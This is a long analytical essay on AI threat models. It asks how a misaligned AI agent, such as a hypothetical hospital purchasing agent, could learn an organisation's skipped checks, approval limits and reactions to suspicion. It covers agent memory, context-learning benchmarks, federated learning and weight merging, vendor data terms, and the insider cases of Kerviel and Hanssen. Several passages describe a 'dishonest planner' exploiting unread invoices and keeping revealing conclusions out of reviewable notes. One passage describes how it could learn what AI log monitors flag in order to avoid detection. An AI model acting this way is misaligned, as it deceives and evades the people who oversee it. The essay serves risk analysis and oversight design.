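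A program called the Global Curator checks each new atom for duplicates and conflicts with those already in the memory and proposes changes, which a human expert accepts, edits or rejects. When an agent starts a task, it describes the situation, such as the supplier, the amount and the subsidiary. The software filters the atoms by their tags, then selects the relevant ones from what remains. Without the filter, a search by meaning could return the wrong subsidiary's rule, because two subsidiaries may have rules with almost the same wording.

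This design beat ordinary search in the SAP experiment, but the nine test documents would probably have fitted into the models' context windows. Kirchdorfer and colleagues didn't test a model that read all nine, because they thought no real company could work that way. The experiment therefore doesn't show how such a model would have done.

A shared memory like this would help a dishonest planner in some ways, because each rule's stated purpose shows which check it serves. But it mainly contains official rules, and people at the company review every entry. The design also accepts records of past work as a source, so if staff kept resolving the same mismatch the same way, that would generate a new atom for review, but the test used only policy documents. A reviewer might also hesitate to approve an atom stating that clerks don't read invoices under $5,000.

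### Learning unfamiliar rules from a text

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to measure how well models learn from text they are given, separately from how well they search for it. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing information that models could not have learned in training. Some contexts used invented information, such as the legal system of a fictional country, while others used altered or obscure real documents. The contexts averaged 10,400 tokens, and each took about 20 hours to prepare, including its tasks. All 1,899 tasks could be solved from the supplied text, but a model that did not see the text solved fewer than 1%.

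With the text, ten leading models solved 17.2% of tasks on average, and GPT-5.1 did best, at 23.7%. The marking was strict, because a task had 16.6 requirements on average and a model had to meet all of them. A model that met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of tasks. Some requirements concerned format, and format errors appeared in 35% of GPT-5.1's failures. So GPT-5.1 probably learned much more from the texts than its score of 23.7% reflects. All-or-nothing marking is still a reasonable measure for a plan in which every step has to work.

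Few of the failures are due to missing information. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the text, and the text stated 71.6% of them outright. In the Tencent and Fudan study, 55% of GPT-5.1's failed answers ignored something in the context, 62% misapplied something, and many did both. The share of failed answers that ignored something was generally smaller for stronger models, but the share that misapplied something was above 60% for all ten models.

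Models did best when the text stated a rule they only had to apply. All ten solved more than 29% of tasks that involved applying written regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. They did worse at giving legal advice, where they had to weigh evidence and judge a situation. They also scored about six points lower on tasks that required them to find a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment. A purchasing policy resembles the easier material, while an invoice log that shows which checks clerks skip resembles the harder material. Longer inputs also hurt performance, with Claude Opus 4.5's success rate falling by more than 20 points between the shortest and longest.

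Those ten models date from 2025. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, September 27, 2026) reports newer scores, with Tencent's Hy4-preview solving 27.6% and Kimi-K3 27.0%. The comparison leaves out the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which may do considerably better, so the current best score is at least 27.6%.

The team mainly wanted to train a small model to learn from context, which turned out to be fairly easy. They took 3,515 public documents and had a model change the names and numbers, so that models could not answer questions about them from memory. In one check, a model that had answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it scored nearly zero after the rewriting. The team then generated questions and kept those that a stronger model could answer with the document but not without it. This produced about 10,000 examples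 without human annotators. Training on them raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score on CL-bench from 13.7% to 24.6%, slightly above that of a model many times its size.

The team chose its documents to match CL-bench's categories, so part of the gain may come from practice for this test. Scores on several other tests of reasoning and long documents also improved, while scores on coding and factual knowledge stayed mostly flat. A low score on context learning therefore looks like a weakness that developers could reduce quickly, and seems a poor basis for long-term confidence.

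Written notes can help a model without any training. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), software turned each context into a set of written skills, which raised GPT-4.1's score from 11.1% to 16.5%. The gain was largest on tasks that involved following a procedure, from 10.4% to 17.6%. But the researchers who traced the requirements also tried twelve existing methods of handling context, and these improved little on giving the model the full text.

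### Messier material and office work

Mailboxes are less tidy than the documents in CL-bench. A companion test, *CL-bench Life* (2026), uses material more like a mailbox's, which Epoch AI's page describes as everyday communication, scattered notes and records of activity. One of its 405 tasks requires the model to find the largest recurring expense in four months of someone's bank statements. In the AllSpark Team's comparison, Hy4-preview again did best, with 21.5%.

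With repeated attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded rose only slowly after the eighth, while the chance that all of them succeeded fell steeply. An agent can get credit on a benchmark for one correct answer out of eight, but to act on its conclusions it would have to know which answer was correct.

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks in a small invented mailbox. The Microsoft researchers wrote 65 messages inspired by themes in Enron's mail and linked them to calendar events, contacts and to-do lists. Eight model setups attempted 206 tasks, such as creating project folders and sorting messages into them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, passing 33.5% of them, while GPT-5.5 passed 27.7%.

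Selecting the right records and connecting them seems to be difficult even in a tiny archive. Sonnet passed eight of nine folder tasks but only three of the 17 tasks that tested coordination. It passed 38% of tasks that involved one kind of record, such as messages, and 17% of those that involved three, though the tasks also differed in other ways. Its failures had little to do with operating the software, since 99.7% of its requests ran without an error. There also wasn't too much to read, since at 130 tokens per message the whole mailbox would take up less than 1% of a one-million-token context window.

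The test has flaws that make the exact rates unreliable. Singh and colleagues found that 54 of the 206 tasks depended on functions the agents lacked or on a different person's mailbox. Sonnet passed 48% of those tasks but only 28% of the rest, possibly because a language model was the only grader for more of the flawed tasks. Agents also kept reading from the original mailbox after making changes, so they could not see those changes when they checked their work. Each setup ran only once, and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

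Newer agents still often fail at long office tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, the best agent passes 47.5% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows. But agents can fail these tasks for many reasons besides not learning local facts.

Continual Learning Bench comes closer to measuring learning on the job. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Snorkel AI built six sequences totaling 301 tasks, in which an agent does better if it uses what it learned earlier. Of the 12 systems tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its earlier experience kept in the context window did best, earning an average reward of 0.196. The same model working through Claude Code, a coding agent that can also keep notes in files, earned 0.185 and cost about a quarter more to run, so extra memory tools don't necessarily help.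 The top score is hard to judge because Snorkel AI and its partners are still measuring how well people do on some of the tasks.

The clearest evidence that practice can produce useful notes comes from coding. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, such notes sharply raised one model's success rate but hardly changed another's, so how much an agent learns from notes evidently depends heavily on the model that reads them.

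### Whether notes can replace learning in the weights

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks some skills can never be learned from notes alone. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a line of students learning the saxophone. The first plays for one session and writes down what she learned. Each later student, who has never played, reads the notes, tries the instrument and adds more. Patel argues that however long the line, no text would let the last student play well at the first attempt. He says experience has to accumulate in the brain, and he expects AI systems to need a similar process for much of what they learn at work. He concludes that they can't do whole jobs as well as people until they have continual learning.

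Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the field can do without continual learning. Transformer quotes him calling it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so attractive that it distracts researchers from more useful work. He says "all we need to do is keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from human learning. If he is right, better use of long context windows and retrieval would be enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a weaker claim, that models at roughly the current level would transform the world even if they never learned continually.

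Learning in the weights is hard because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One workaround, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The publication Transformer compares this to sticking notes in a cookbook, which works for changing recipes but wouldn't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. Google researchers have proposed designs in which part of the model keeps updating during use. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said one of these designs, Nested Learning, probably just makes models forget a little less. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. Patel's essay, which mentions a June 2026 model release, still treats continual learning as a future development.

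Separate weights for each customer could also be expensive, because developers save money by running many requests through the same weights at once. Patel roughly estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 is efficient only when it handles more than 2,400 requests simultaneously, and that a single user with private weights might pay over 100 times as much per request. A large company could generate enough traffic, but the hospital with 500 licences probably couldn't. The problem would be much smaller if low-rank adaptation could hold what a model learned about a company.

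Some experiments on predicting people's choices support Patel's view. In the phone-use study by Shaikh and colleagues and the writing-forum study by Spangher and colleagues, training captured something that a search or a written rule had missed. The SAP assistant and the coding agents support Lambert's view, because they improved a great deal from text in their context windows alone.

The saxophone example is misleading about office work in one respect. Patel's students start with no skill, whereas a model already has general skills from its training. The model is more like an experienced saxophonist who joins an unfamiliar band for one evening. She could get through the concert with a sheet listing the songs, the keys and who plays the first solo. The sheet would be less help in recognizing the small movement the drummer makes just before he slows down.

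### Which strategic facts fit in a note

At the hospital, a dishonest planner would need knowledge ranging from facts that fit in a single sentence to something closer to the saxophonist's feel for the drummer. The table sorts some of this knowledge by whether a note could preserve it between sessions.

| What the planner needs to know | Where it would learn this | Would a note be enough? |
|---|---|---|
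| The finance director signs orders above $20,000 | One sentence in the purchasing rules | Yes |
| The director will be away in late August | The leave calendar | Yes, until the dates change |
| Clerks approve invoices under $5,000 unread | A pattern in the invoice log | Yes, once the agent has found the pattern |
| Which unusual orders the director questions | Several hundred past decisions | Partly |
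| Whether a colleague's question about an order is casual or suspicious | Long contact with that colleague | Mostly not |

An agent can read a stated rule once and use it immediately, while a new employee might take weeks to hear about every rule. The SAP assistant followed new rules without practice. Names, dates and signature limits also show a planner which attempts would certainly fail. Agents could therefore learn early much of what they need to avoid obvious blunders, provided that they find the relevant rules and apply them. Results from CL-bench suggest that they often misapply rules that are in plain view. If an agent got each fact right 92% of the time, a plan that depended on ten facts would have all ten right only 43% of the time.

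Patterns such as the clerks' unread invoices take more work to find, and current models are worse at finding them. But an agent needs to find a pattern only once, because one line in its notes lets every later session use it. A wrong line is a danger for the planner, because later sessions would rely on it without going back to the evidence.

The last two facts in the table, which concern how people respond when something looks odd, are closer to skills. Notes could record that the director once queried a duplicated invoice, and a model's general knowledge of how people write would help it interpret his next message. Notes would probably still miss something, as written criteria did when Spangher and colleagues compared them with a trained model. Nobody has made the same comparison for an official's reactions to suspicious orders, and there would be too few examples to train a model on anyway.

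Keeping local knowledge in notes rather than in the weights also gives employers a safeguard, because they can read, correct and delete the notes. A misaligned agent could leave its most revealing conclusions out of the notes, but it would then have to work them out again in every session.

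## Whether separate deployments pool what they learn

An agent's notes at one hospital don't help a copy at another hospital that can't read them. That is why one purchasing agent's discovery about a distributor's inspections never reached the copy in another city. The developer could let the copies share what they learn by training on their experiences and giving all of them the resulting weights.

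### Learning in parallel

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described this advantage when he left Google in May 2023. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he compared a model's copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns. In remarks published by MIT Sloan, he said that people have to teach each other, which he called "a long, painful process".

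His comparison fits the way developers train models. During training, many copies process different text at the same time, and software combines their updates. It didn't fit chatbots in use, whose weights stayed fixed while they talked to people. Steinhardt (2023) extended the idea, which he credited to Hinton, to deployed models in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* He imagined ChatGPT learning something from each conversation and sending the change to a central server, which would average all the changes and apply the result to every copy.

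In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt estimates that by 2030 a developer could have a million copies of a model learning in parallel at human speed. He reaches that figure in two ways. The computers used to train the model could run about 1.5 million copies of it, and 250 million daily users who each wanted a few minutes of text would demand about a million person-days of text every day. He equates this to 2,500 years of human learning per day, and warns that somebody could direct such learning at human behavior to manipulate people.

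But this experience would be spread thinly. If a million copies each spent a day in a different office, the model would learn a lot about offices in general but only a day's worth about each one.

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel wrote that once AI systems could learn on the job, they could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies," so that one AI would in effect learn every job in the world. He thought this might quickly produce a superintelligence without better algorithms, but he gave only even odds that AI would learn office work as well as people do by 2032.

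One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied that he would give even odds by the end of 2028. In the scenario, developers start with a crude method, adding a round of training every week, and later every day, on a growing amount of data from real work. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that AI systems learn less than people from each example. He expects them to make up for this partly by learning something once and using it in many copies.

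In August 2026, Patel conceded in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that merging many customers' separately updated weights into the main model may be harder than updating one customer's weights. He expects developers to solve that problem too.

### What averaging keeps and loses

The standard method for averaging dates from 2016. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted Google to be able to learn from what people typed and photographed on their phones without collecting it. In their method, which they called federated learning, a server sends the current weights to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains its copy on its own data and sends back only an update to the weights. The server then computes the new weights as

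*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *w*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ stands for the weights that phone *k* reached, *n*ₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and *n* is the total number of examples across all the selected phones. If only two phones were selected, one with 3,000 examples and the other with 1,000, the first would count for three-quarters of the average. The server then sends out the new weights and the next round begins.

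Averaging weights can also ruin a model. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognize handwritten digits, giving each a different set of 600 examples. The average of the two networks performed badly when they started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it did much better on the full set of examples than either network alone. Copies of a deployed model also share their starting weights.

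Copies of a model may no longer merge well if they train apart for too long. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) explains that merging tends to work because the copies share much of their training, and links poor results to overtraining each copy on its own task. This is a problem for pooling local facts, because a copy may have to train hard on one office's records to memorize them.

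Merging separately trained versions in a single step uses a related formula, which *Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (2026) gives as

*W* = *W*₀ + λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T)

*W*₀ is the original weights, Δ₁ is the change made by training on the first customer's data, and so on for *T* customers. λ scales the changes. Suppose a developer merges versions trained at 1,000 hospitals. If λ is 1/1,000, the result is a plain average, and the change that recorded the distributor's habits shrinks to a thousandth of its size. If λ is 1, each change keeps its full strength, but changes that push the same weights in different directions interfere with one another.

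A lesson that many copies learned separately survives averaging, because their changes point the same way. If clerks at 700 of the 1,000 hospitals approved small invoices without reading them, the merged model would probably predict the same at the next hospital. Averaging therefore favors knowledge that many offices share over facts that only one has. Repeated rounds of averaging, as in federated learning, preserve a fact that only one copy has seen better than a single merge does, because that copy's updates move the merged model toward the fact again in each round, and the other copies' updates mostly don't move it away.

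Adding more copies eventually brings little benefit, at least for common lessons. If the copies' updates contain independent random errors, averaging 100 of them cuts the typical error to a tenth, and averaging 10,000 cuts it to a hundredth, after which another 10,000 copies would hardly matter. McMahan and colleagues saw diminishing returns beyond a certain number of phones. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, cites a finding that most of the benefit of merging comes from the first few models. Steinhardt was more confident about large numbers, since developers already average over batches of millions of examples, but he also expected the gains to shrink above a critical batch size.

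Local facts don't run out in this way, because each new office has its own finance director. The difficulty is storing them all. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well small adjustments to a released model's weights could hold new facts. Across several openly available models, the adjustments stored 83–99% of a collection of real facts. The models could also combine facts that had appeared in separate sentences, so they had learned more than the wording.

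A model that trained on 3,000 facts at once recalled 61.2% of them. When the researchers split the same facts into successive batches, it recalled only about a fifth as many. Rehearsal, which mixes a sample of earlier material into each new batch, raised recall to 31.0%. A vendor that updated its model every week would face the same problem, and it could rehearse only if it had kept some of its earlier customers' records.

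### What vendors may do with customers' data

For now, vendors normally keep the weights of their deployed models fixed and store an agent's memory separately for each customer. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company does not train on business customers' inputs or outputs unless they opt in. This covers the business, education and health care versions of ChatGPT, as well as the API. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft made similar promises to business customers in 2025.

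Consumer terms are looser. In August 2025, Anthropic asked people on its consumer plans to choose whether it could train on their chats. That choice matters to employers whose staff connect work email to personal accounts.

Patel thinks business terms will loosen as well. If real use becomes the main way that models improve, he expects developers to offer discounts to companies that allow training on their sessions, especially those involving difficult and valuable work. Developers might also refuse their best models to companies that don't allow it. He also expects companies to try to avoid depending on one vendor, because an AI that has spent months learning a company's ways would be as costly to replace as an experienced employee. The hospital might accept the discount if it considered its purchasing records harmless, although they show how its checks work.

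A vendor that promises not to train on data may still keep it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic requires business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days if they want to use its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule but considers it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

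OpenAI was testing an alternative called Private Safety Processing. It looks for signs of misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined warning without the conversations. The records stay on the customer's systems, or with OpenAI under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI planned a wider release in September.

Storing conversations doesn't by itself pool what separate deployments learn, because it doesn't change the model's weights. It may even help against a misaligned AI, since a reviewer who could read many sessions together would have a better chance of noticing preparations that a copy had spread across them.

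With federated learning, a vendor could also train on a hospital's mail without ever holding a copy of it, and a contract that limits only storage would not prevent this. McMahan and colleagues argue that updates reveal much less than the original data, but note that an update can still expose private information. In one simple kind of model, it reveals exactly which words a person typed. Averaging many people's updates makes that information harder to extract.

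Agents can also share what they learn as text, without changing their weights. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) describes a system in which one employee's AI assistant can question a colleague's. If Alice has trouble connecting a login system, her assistant can ask Bob's, which returns the reasoning Bob recorded when he solved the same problem three months earlier. A central server helps the assistants find each other but stores none of the content, and employees decide what others may ask for.

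Sundaresan built a prototype but did not measure whether it helps anyone. He describes how teams invent their own names for the same thing, so a search can fail even when a colleague has the answer. The system links people within one organization. Two hospitals would have less reason to connect their agents, and each would worry about confidential records.

### Workplace records from other sources

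A model can learn from office records even if no vendor trains on its customers' data. Enron's emails are part of the Pile, a collection of text that researchers have used to train language models. A failed startup leaves a similar archive of chats, code and project records, and its owners may have little reason to refuse an offer for it. An AI vendor's terms with the startup would not bind the buyer, although privacy law and the startup's own contracts might restrict the sale.

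Developers have a motive to look for such records. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, said in 2024 that a lack of data was the biggest obstacle to many abilities his company at the time wanted to build into models. He added that nobody had a pool of valuable data on agents' work "just sitting around anywhere." Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes the remark and describes how Meta began to collect such data from its own staff.

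Meta announced the program, called the Model Capability Initiative, to employees in April 2026. Software on US employees' computers recorded keystrokes, clicks, mouse movements and occasional screenshots. Meta said it needed examples of how people use computers, such as how they choose from a dropdown menu, and would not use the data in performance reviews. Employees could not opt out on a work laptop, and the approved applications included Gmail. Meta did not run the program in Europe, where privacy and labor laws prevent this kind of monitoring.

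More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the program. In early June, Meta strengthened its privacy protections, let some staff request exemptions and let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). On June 18, the company learned that staff throughout Meta could open the recorded data. Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* reports that a first repair failed and Meta then suspended the program.

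Meta's program to collect employee activity as AI training data was still suspended in mid-September, according to Mathur (2026), *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*. Meta had not canceled it and indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned. The program was meant to teach models how to use menus, but the exposed data included private conversations between employees. Meta has not explained whether it trained any model on the data.

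### Offices in general and one office in particular

Training on such records could teach a model how people use office software, how offices usually work, and facts about the office that produced the records. Meta's stated purpose was to teach how people use office software. An archive from a failed startup could teach a lot about how small companies make decisions, but the names and approval limits in it would be useless to a planner because the company no longer exists. Records from a working hospital could teach both how hospitals generally work and current facts about that hospital.

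Models sometimes memorize facts from a single training document. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the passages had appeared in just one training document, though often many times within it. But a model that can complete a passage from its training data may still be unable to use the facts in it when they are relevant.

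Models answer questions much more reliably when the relevant facts are repeated in their training data. Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, matched trivia questions with the relevant training documents. One large model answered about a quarter of the questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than half when there were around 10,000.

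The hospital's $20,000 signature limit might appear in its mail hundreds of times, so a model trained on that mail could well remember it. The distributor's habit of skipping inspections might appear only once. To help a model remember it, a developer could repeat and rephrase it in the training data, as people do when they deliberately train facts into a model, but no developer has a commercial reason to do this for one hospital's returns. An agent at the hospital could read about the habit in the mailbox anyway, so memorization matters more for copies elsewhere or for an agent that has lost access.

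Pooling could help a misaligned AI more by giving it general knowledge of rare events. A single office's records contain few examples of how people react to theft. Suppose a hospital uncovers one purchasing fraud every 20 years on average. An agent with five years of its mail has less than a one in four chance of finding an investigation there. A model trained on five years of mail from 2,000 such hospitals would have seen about 500. It could learn what usually arouses suspicion, whom staff tend to call first, and how a colleague's messages change when he no longer believes an explanation. An agent running on that model at a particular hospital could then get the names from the staff list.

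Two things limit this advantage. Models have already read many court records and audit reports about fraud, so the mail would add mainly the everyday messages that such documents leave out. Offices may also differ too much for the general pattern to be reliable. Jacobs and Watts found that a firm's industry was only weakly related to the shape of its email network, and a merged model might expect hospital staff to call the auditors when at this hospital they would ask the deputy. Researchers could measure how much of the advantage remains by training a model on investigations at many organizations, then comparing its predictions for an unfamiliar organization with those it made before training.

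Pooling would also affect how likely some copies are to make early, visible mistakes. In titotal's simulation, warnings came much later if the AI systems shared most of their errors. Training on pooled experience would keep the copies alike, and a mistake that exposed one copy could teach the others to avoid it. Patel expects AI systems to be more diverse if they learn from different experiences, which would make it more likely that one of them misjudges its chances and acts too soon. He also warns that a user of a shared model might be able to plant a hidden instruction that reaches everyone.

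The copies have little control over this. Under the methods described here, the developer decides which records to train on and when to release the new weights, so it can examine both first. For example, it could leave fraud investigations out of the training data for a model meant to place orders without making the model much worse at that job.

That opportunity helps least when the records describe the developer itself. Customer contracts don't stop a developer from training on its own staff's messages, which could describe how it monitors its AI systems. Meta launched its recording program in its AI unit.

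## What human insiders show about legitimate access

People learn how an organization works by doing their jobs, and a few have used that knowledge against it. These insiders, who misuse access that an organization gave them legitimately, are the closest observed parallel to a misaligned AI that learns from its work. But they had advantages that an AI agent may lack, including colleagues who confided in them and years of watching how people behaved.

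### Five years in the offices that check trades

Jérôme Kerviel joined the French bank Société Générale in 2000 and spent five years in its middle offices, which process and check traders' transactions. He became a trader in 2005. According to Société Générale's *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008), his earlier work had given him a very good understanding of all the bank's processing and control procedures.

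Kerviel's desk at Société Générale was supposed to profit from small price differences between nearly identical investments, which carries little risk. He instead bet on whether markets would rise or fall, and entered fictitious trades that made the bets look balanced. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's inspectors, describes how his manager noticed in July 2005 a position of about €10 million that Kerviel should not have held. The manager reprimanded him, but kept no formal record and missed the fictitious trades. By August 2006, the hidden positions had reached about €140 million.

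They grew enormously after that manager resigned in January 2007. The bank had no replacement until April, and in March Kerviel himself approved the results of his main portfolio. By the end of that month, his hidden position was about €5.6 billion. He was taking advantage of a gap in supervision, the kind of local, short-lived circumstance that Hayek thought central planners would miss.

Staff in the control departments mostly did the checks their procedures required, but they didn't routinely look further. Kerviel's trades set off 93 alerts, and staff were too ready to accept his explanations, according to Risk.net's *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*. One employee who questioned him in January 2008 later admitted not understanding his answer. Kerviel had worked in such departments himself, so he was well placed to guess what explanations would satisfy them.

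Kerviel was caught because two departments used the same data. On January 9, 2008, after staff had asked about eight fictitious trades, he canceled them. The alert disappeared from the risk department's daily report, and the department considered the problem solved. But the accounting division had received its copy of the data the day before, to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold. Its results on January 15 were far too high, and the accountants traced them to the eight trades. On January 19, a large bank, supposedly the other party, did not recognize the trades, and Kerviel admitted that he had made unauthorized ones. Even after nearly eight years at the bank, he had apparently overlooked the second use of the data, or could do nothing about it.

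By then his position was about €49 billion, on a desk with a risk limit of €125 million. The bank lost €4.9 billion. In 2010, a French court convicted Kerviel and sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended.

Both accounts come from the bank, which had an interest in making the fraud look hard to detect, and they differ on how far he went beyond his own access. In its January note, Société Générale accused him of using colleagues' access codes, but its inspectors reported in May that they had found no sign that he had used anyone's login without that person's knowledge. They did find he had used a function meant for trading assistants, which the software also let traders use, so the bank had not applied least privilege. They also suspected that his assistant had helped him, but couldn't question the assistant during the criminal investigation.

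### Two decades inside the FBI

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976. In November 1979, eight months after he moved to a counterintelligence squad in New York, he began selling secrets to Soviet military intelligence. He spied in three periods (1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001), and the FBI arrested him in February 2001. He had betrayed dozens of people who were secretly helping the United States, and at least three of them were executed. In 2002 a court sentenced him to life in prison. The US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General examined the case in *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003).

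Several of his posts gave him access to far more than his own tasks required. In New York, he spent hours in an unmonitored file room reading about Soviet espionage cases, and later managed the office's counterintelligence database. In the early 1980s he worked in a headquarters budget unit that had to justify the FBI's spending to Congress, so he could see sensitive information from every part of the Intelligence Division. An organization that gave an AI agent the same routine job would have to give it much of the same access.

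From 1995, Hanssen held an unsupervised liaison post at the State Department that took no more than a few hours a day. His FBI computer could open thousands of classified documents that he had no need to see, and he often searched them for his own name to find out whether he was under investigation. The system could have produced a record of these searches, but the FBI reviewed such records only after an allegation. In 1999 he found files about the FBI's search for a spy working for Russia, which the FBI had not intended to be in the system. Hanssen was the spy, but the files showed that the investigators suspected a CIA officer.

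The inspector general's team rejected the idea that Hanssen was a "master spy" and described much of his conduct as reckless. In 1993, he approached a Russian intelligence officer in the garage of the officer's apartment building, told him he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB, and offered him a package of secrets. The officer refused it and reported him. Russia protested to the US government, apparently because it thought the approach was an official trick. Hanssen had first dealt with Soviet intelligence 14 years earlier, but he still misjudged how this officer would react to an unusual offer.

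The FBI investigated after this mistake but didn't identify him, and he followed the investigation on the bureau's own computer system. Colleagues who realized he couldn't be trusted with sensitive information tried informally to limit his access, but the FBI took no formal action. When he broke into colleagues' computer files, he avoided trouble by reporting it as a demonstration of poor security. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's home, and the supervisor dismissed the concern. The FBI identified Hanssen in late 2000 from information it had received.

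The Kerviel and Hanssen cases support only part of the optimistic argument. Both men knew their institutions well and still made mistakes that colleagues noticed, so an AI with less local knowledge would probably make them too. But the optimists also expect people to respond to visible mistakes, and in both cases people ignored warnings for years. An employer might act faster against an AI agent, because switching off software is easier than accusing a colleague. Both cases are famous partly because they went on for so long, so they are a poor guide to how quickly employers usually catch an insider.

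### What the fraud figures can and cannot show

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers a larger sample of 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded their own employers. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Losses were larger when the main perpetrator had worked for the employer longer.

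| Length of service | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 10% | $50,000 | $10,000–$240,000 |
| 1–5 years | 45% | $100,000 | $20,000–$494,000 |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $138,000 | $30,000–$984,000 |
| More than 10 years | 21% | $200,000 | $32,000–$1,100,000 |

One would expect this pattern if people learned over time which checks their colleagues really do. But long-serving people also tend to be more senior, and senior people control more money and have more authority to override objections. The median loss was $50,000 for ordinary employees, $125,000 for managers and $475,000 for owners and executives. The median times to detection were 8, 14 and 23 months, respectively.

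Seniority alone could produce a rise like the one in the table. Suppose that every dishonest employee stole $50,000 and every dishonest manager $125,000, however long they had worked there. If managers made up 20% of the fraudsters in their first year and 80% of those with more than ten years' service, the average loss would rise from $65,000 to $110,000, even though experience made no difference. The comparison could also be distorted because people caught in their first year have had at most a year to steal. A better test would compare people of the same rank, with similar access, who had worked at their company for different lengths of time.

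The ranges in the table also overlap widely. A quarter of the perpetrators with more than ten years' service caused losses of $32,000 or less, while a quarter of the newcomers caused losses of $240,000 or more. One reason may be that many frauds require little knowledge of an organization's checks. The main weakness was a lack of controls in 33% of cases and a lack of management review in another 18%. An agent might quickly discover a missing check, as the hospital agent did when it saw in the invoice log that clerks approved small invoices without reading them.

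The survey includes only cases in which an investigator was reasonably sure of having identified the culprit, so it omits frauds that nobody noticed or solved. Investigators also described only the largest case they had handled in the period, so small frauds are underrepresented. If as many frauds went undetected as investigators solved, only about a quarter of all frauds would come to light within 12 months, instead of half. If experienced people are better at avoiding detection, the table understates the advantage of long service. Nobody knows how many cases are missing, so the figures can't show how often insiders succeed.

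The frauds in the survey give some idea of how insiders fail. Tips exposed 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so roughly one fraud in four came to light because an employee reported it. In those cases the perpetrators failed to foresee what a colleague would notice or whether that colleague would speak up, though the survey doesn't show how many had considered the risk and gone ahead anyway.

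### How far the comparison with AI holds

Kerviel and Hanssen learned much of what they needed from their assigned work, and an agent could do the same. They also benefited from knowing how practice differed from the written rules. Kerviel could rely on staff to accept an explanation, and Hanssen could search for his own name because nobody reviewed the searches. An agent that reviewed a hospital's fraud alerts would gain the same kind of knowledge.

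But human insiders learn much that an agent would miss. They overhear conversations, notice that someone looks worried, and hear things in confidence that nobody would put in writing. Société Générale's inspectors described Kerviel's network of personal relationships inside the bank as extensive, although they found no sign that it had helped him commit the fraud. An agent that works only through software can't socialize in person with the people who check its work.

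Employers also have more control over what an AI agent remembers than over what a person does. Kerviel kept what he had learned in the control offices when he became a trader, but a bank that moved an agent from checking trades to making them could delete its notes.

Software can log everything an AI agent opens and sends, but employers can't log what a person thinks or says at home. These logs would be a strong safeguard if people reviewed them, but the FBI didn't notice Hanssen searching its case system for his own name because nobody routinely checked the logs. Reading every log by hand would cost too much, so employers would probably rely on other AI systems to select suspicious entries. A misaligned agent that learned how those systems select entries could use that knowledge to avoid detection, much as Kerviel used his knowledge of his bank's controls to hide his trades.

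Other differences would make an AI insider harder to catch. In an ACFE survey of investigators, 84% of perpetrators had shown at least one of 20 behavioral warning signs. The most common were living beyond their means (39%) and financial difficulties (29%). Hanssen's relatives became suspicious because of cash in his dresser drawer. An agent has no personal spending or debts for colleagues to notice, so they would have to notice something in its work.

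The comparison with human insiders also understates the danger when one AI system does many jobs. Kerviel spent five years in the control offices before he could use what he learned there as a trader. If a bank used copies of one model in both places, the same system would be checking trades and making them at the same time, though the copies would still have to share what they learned.

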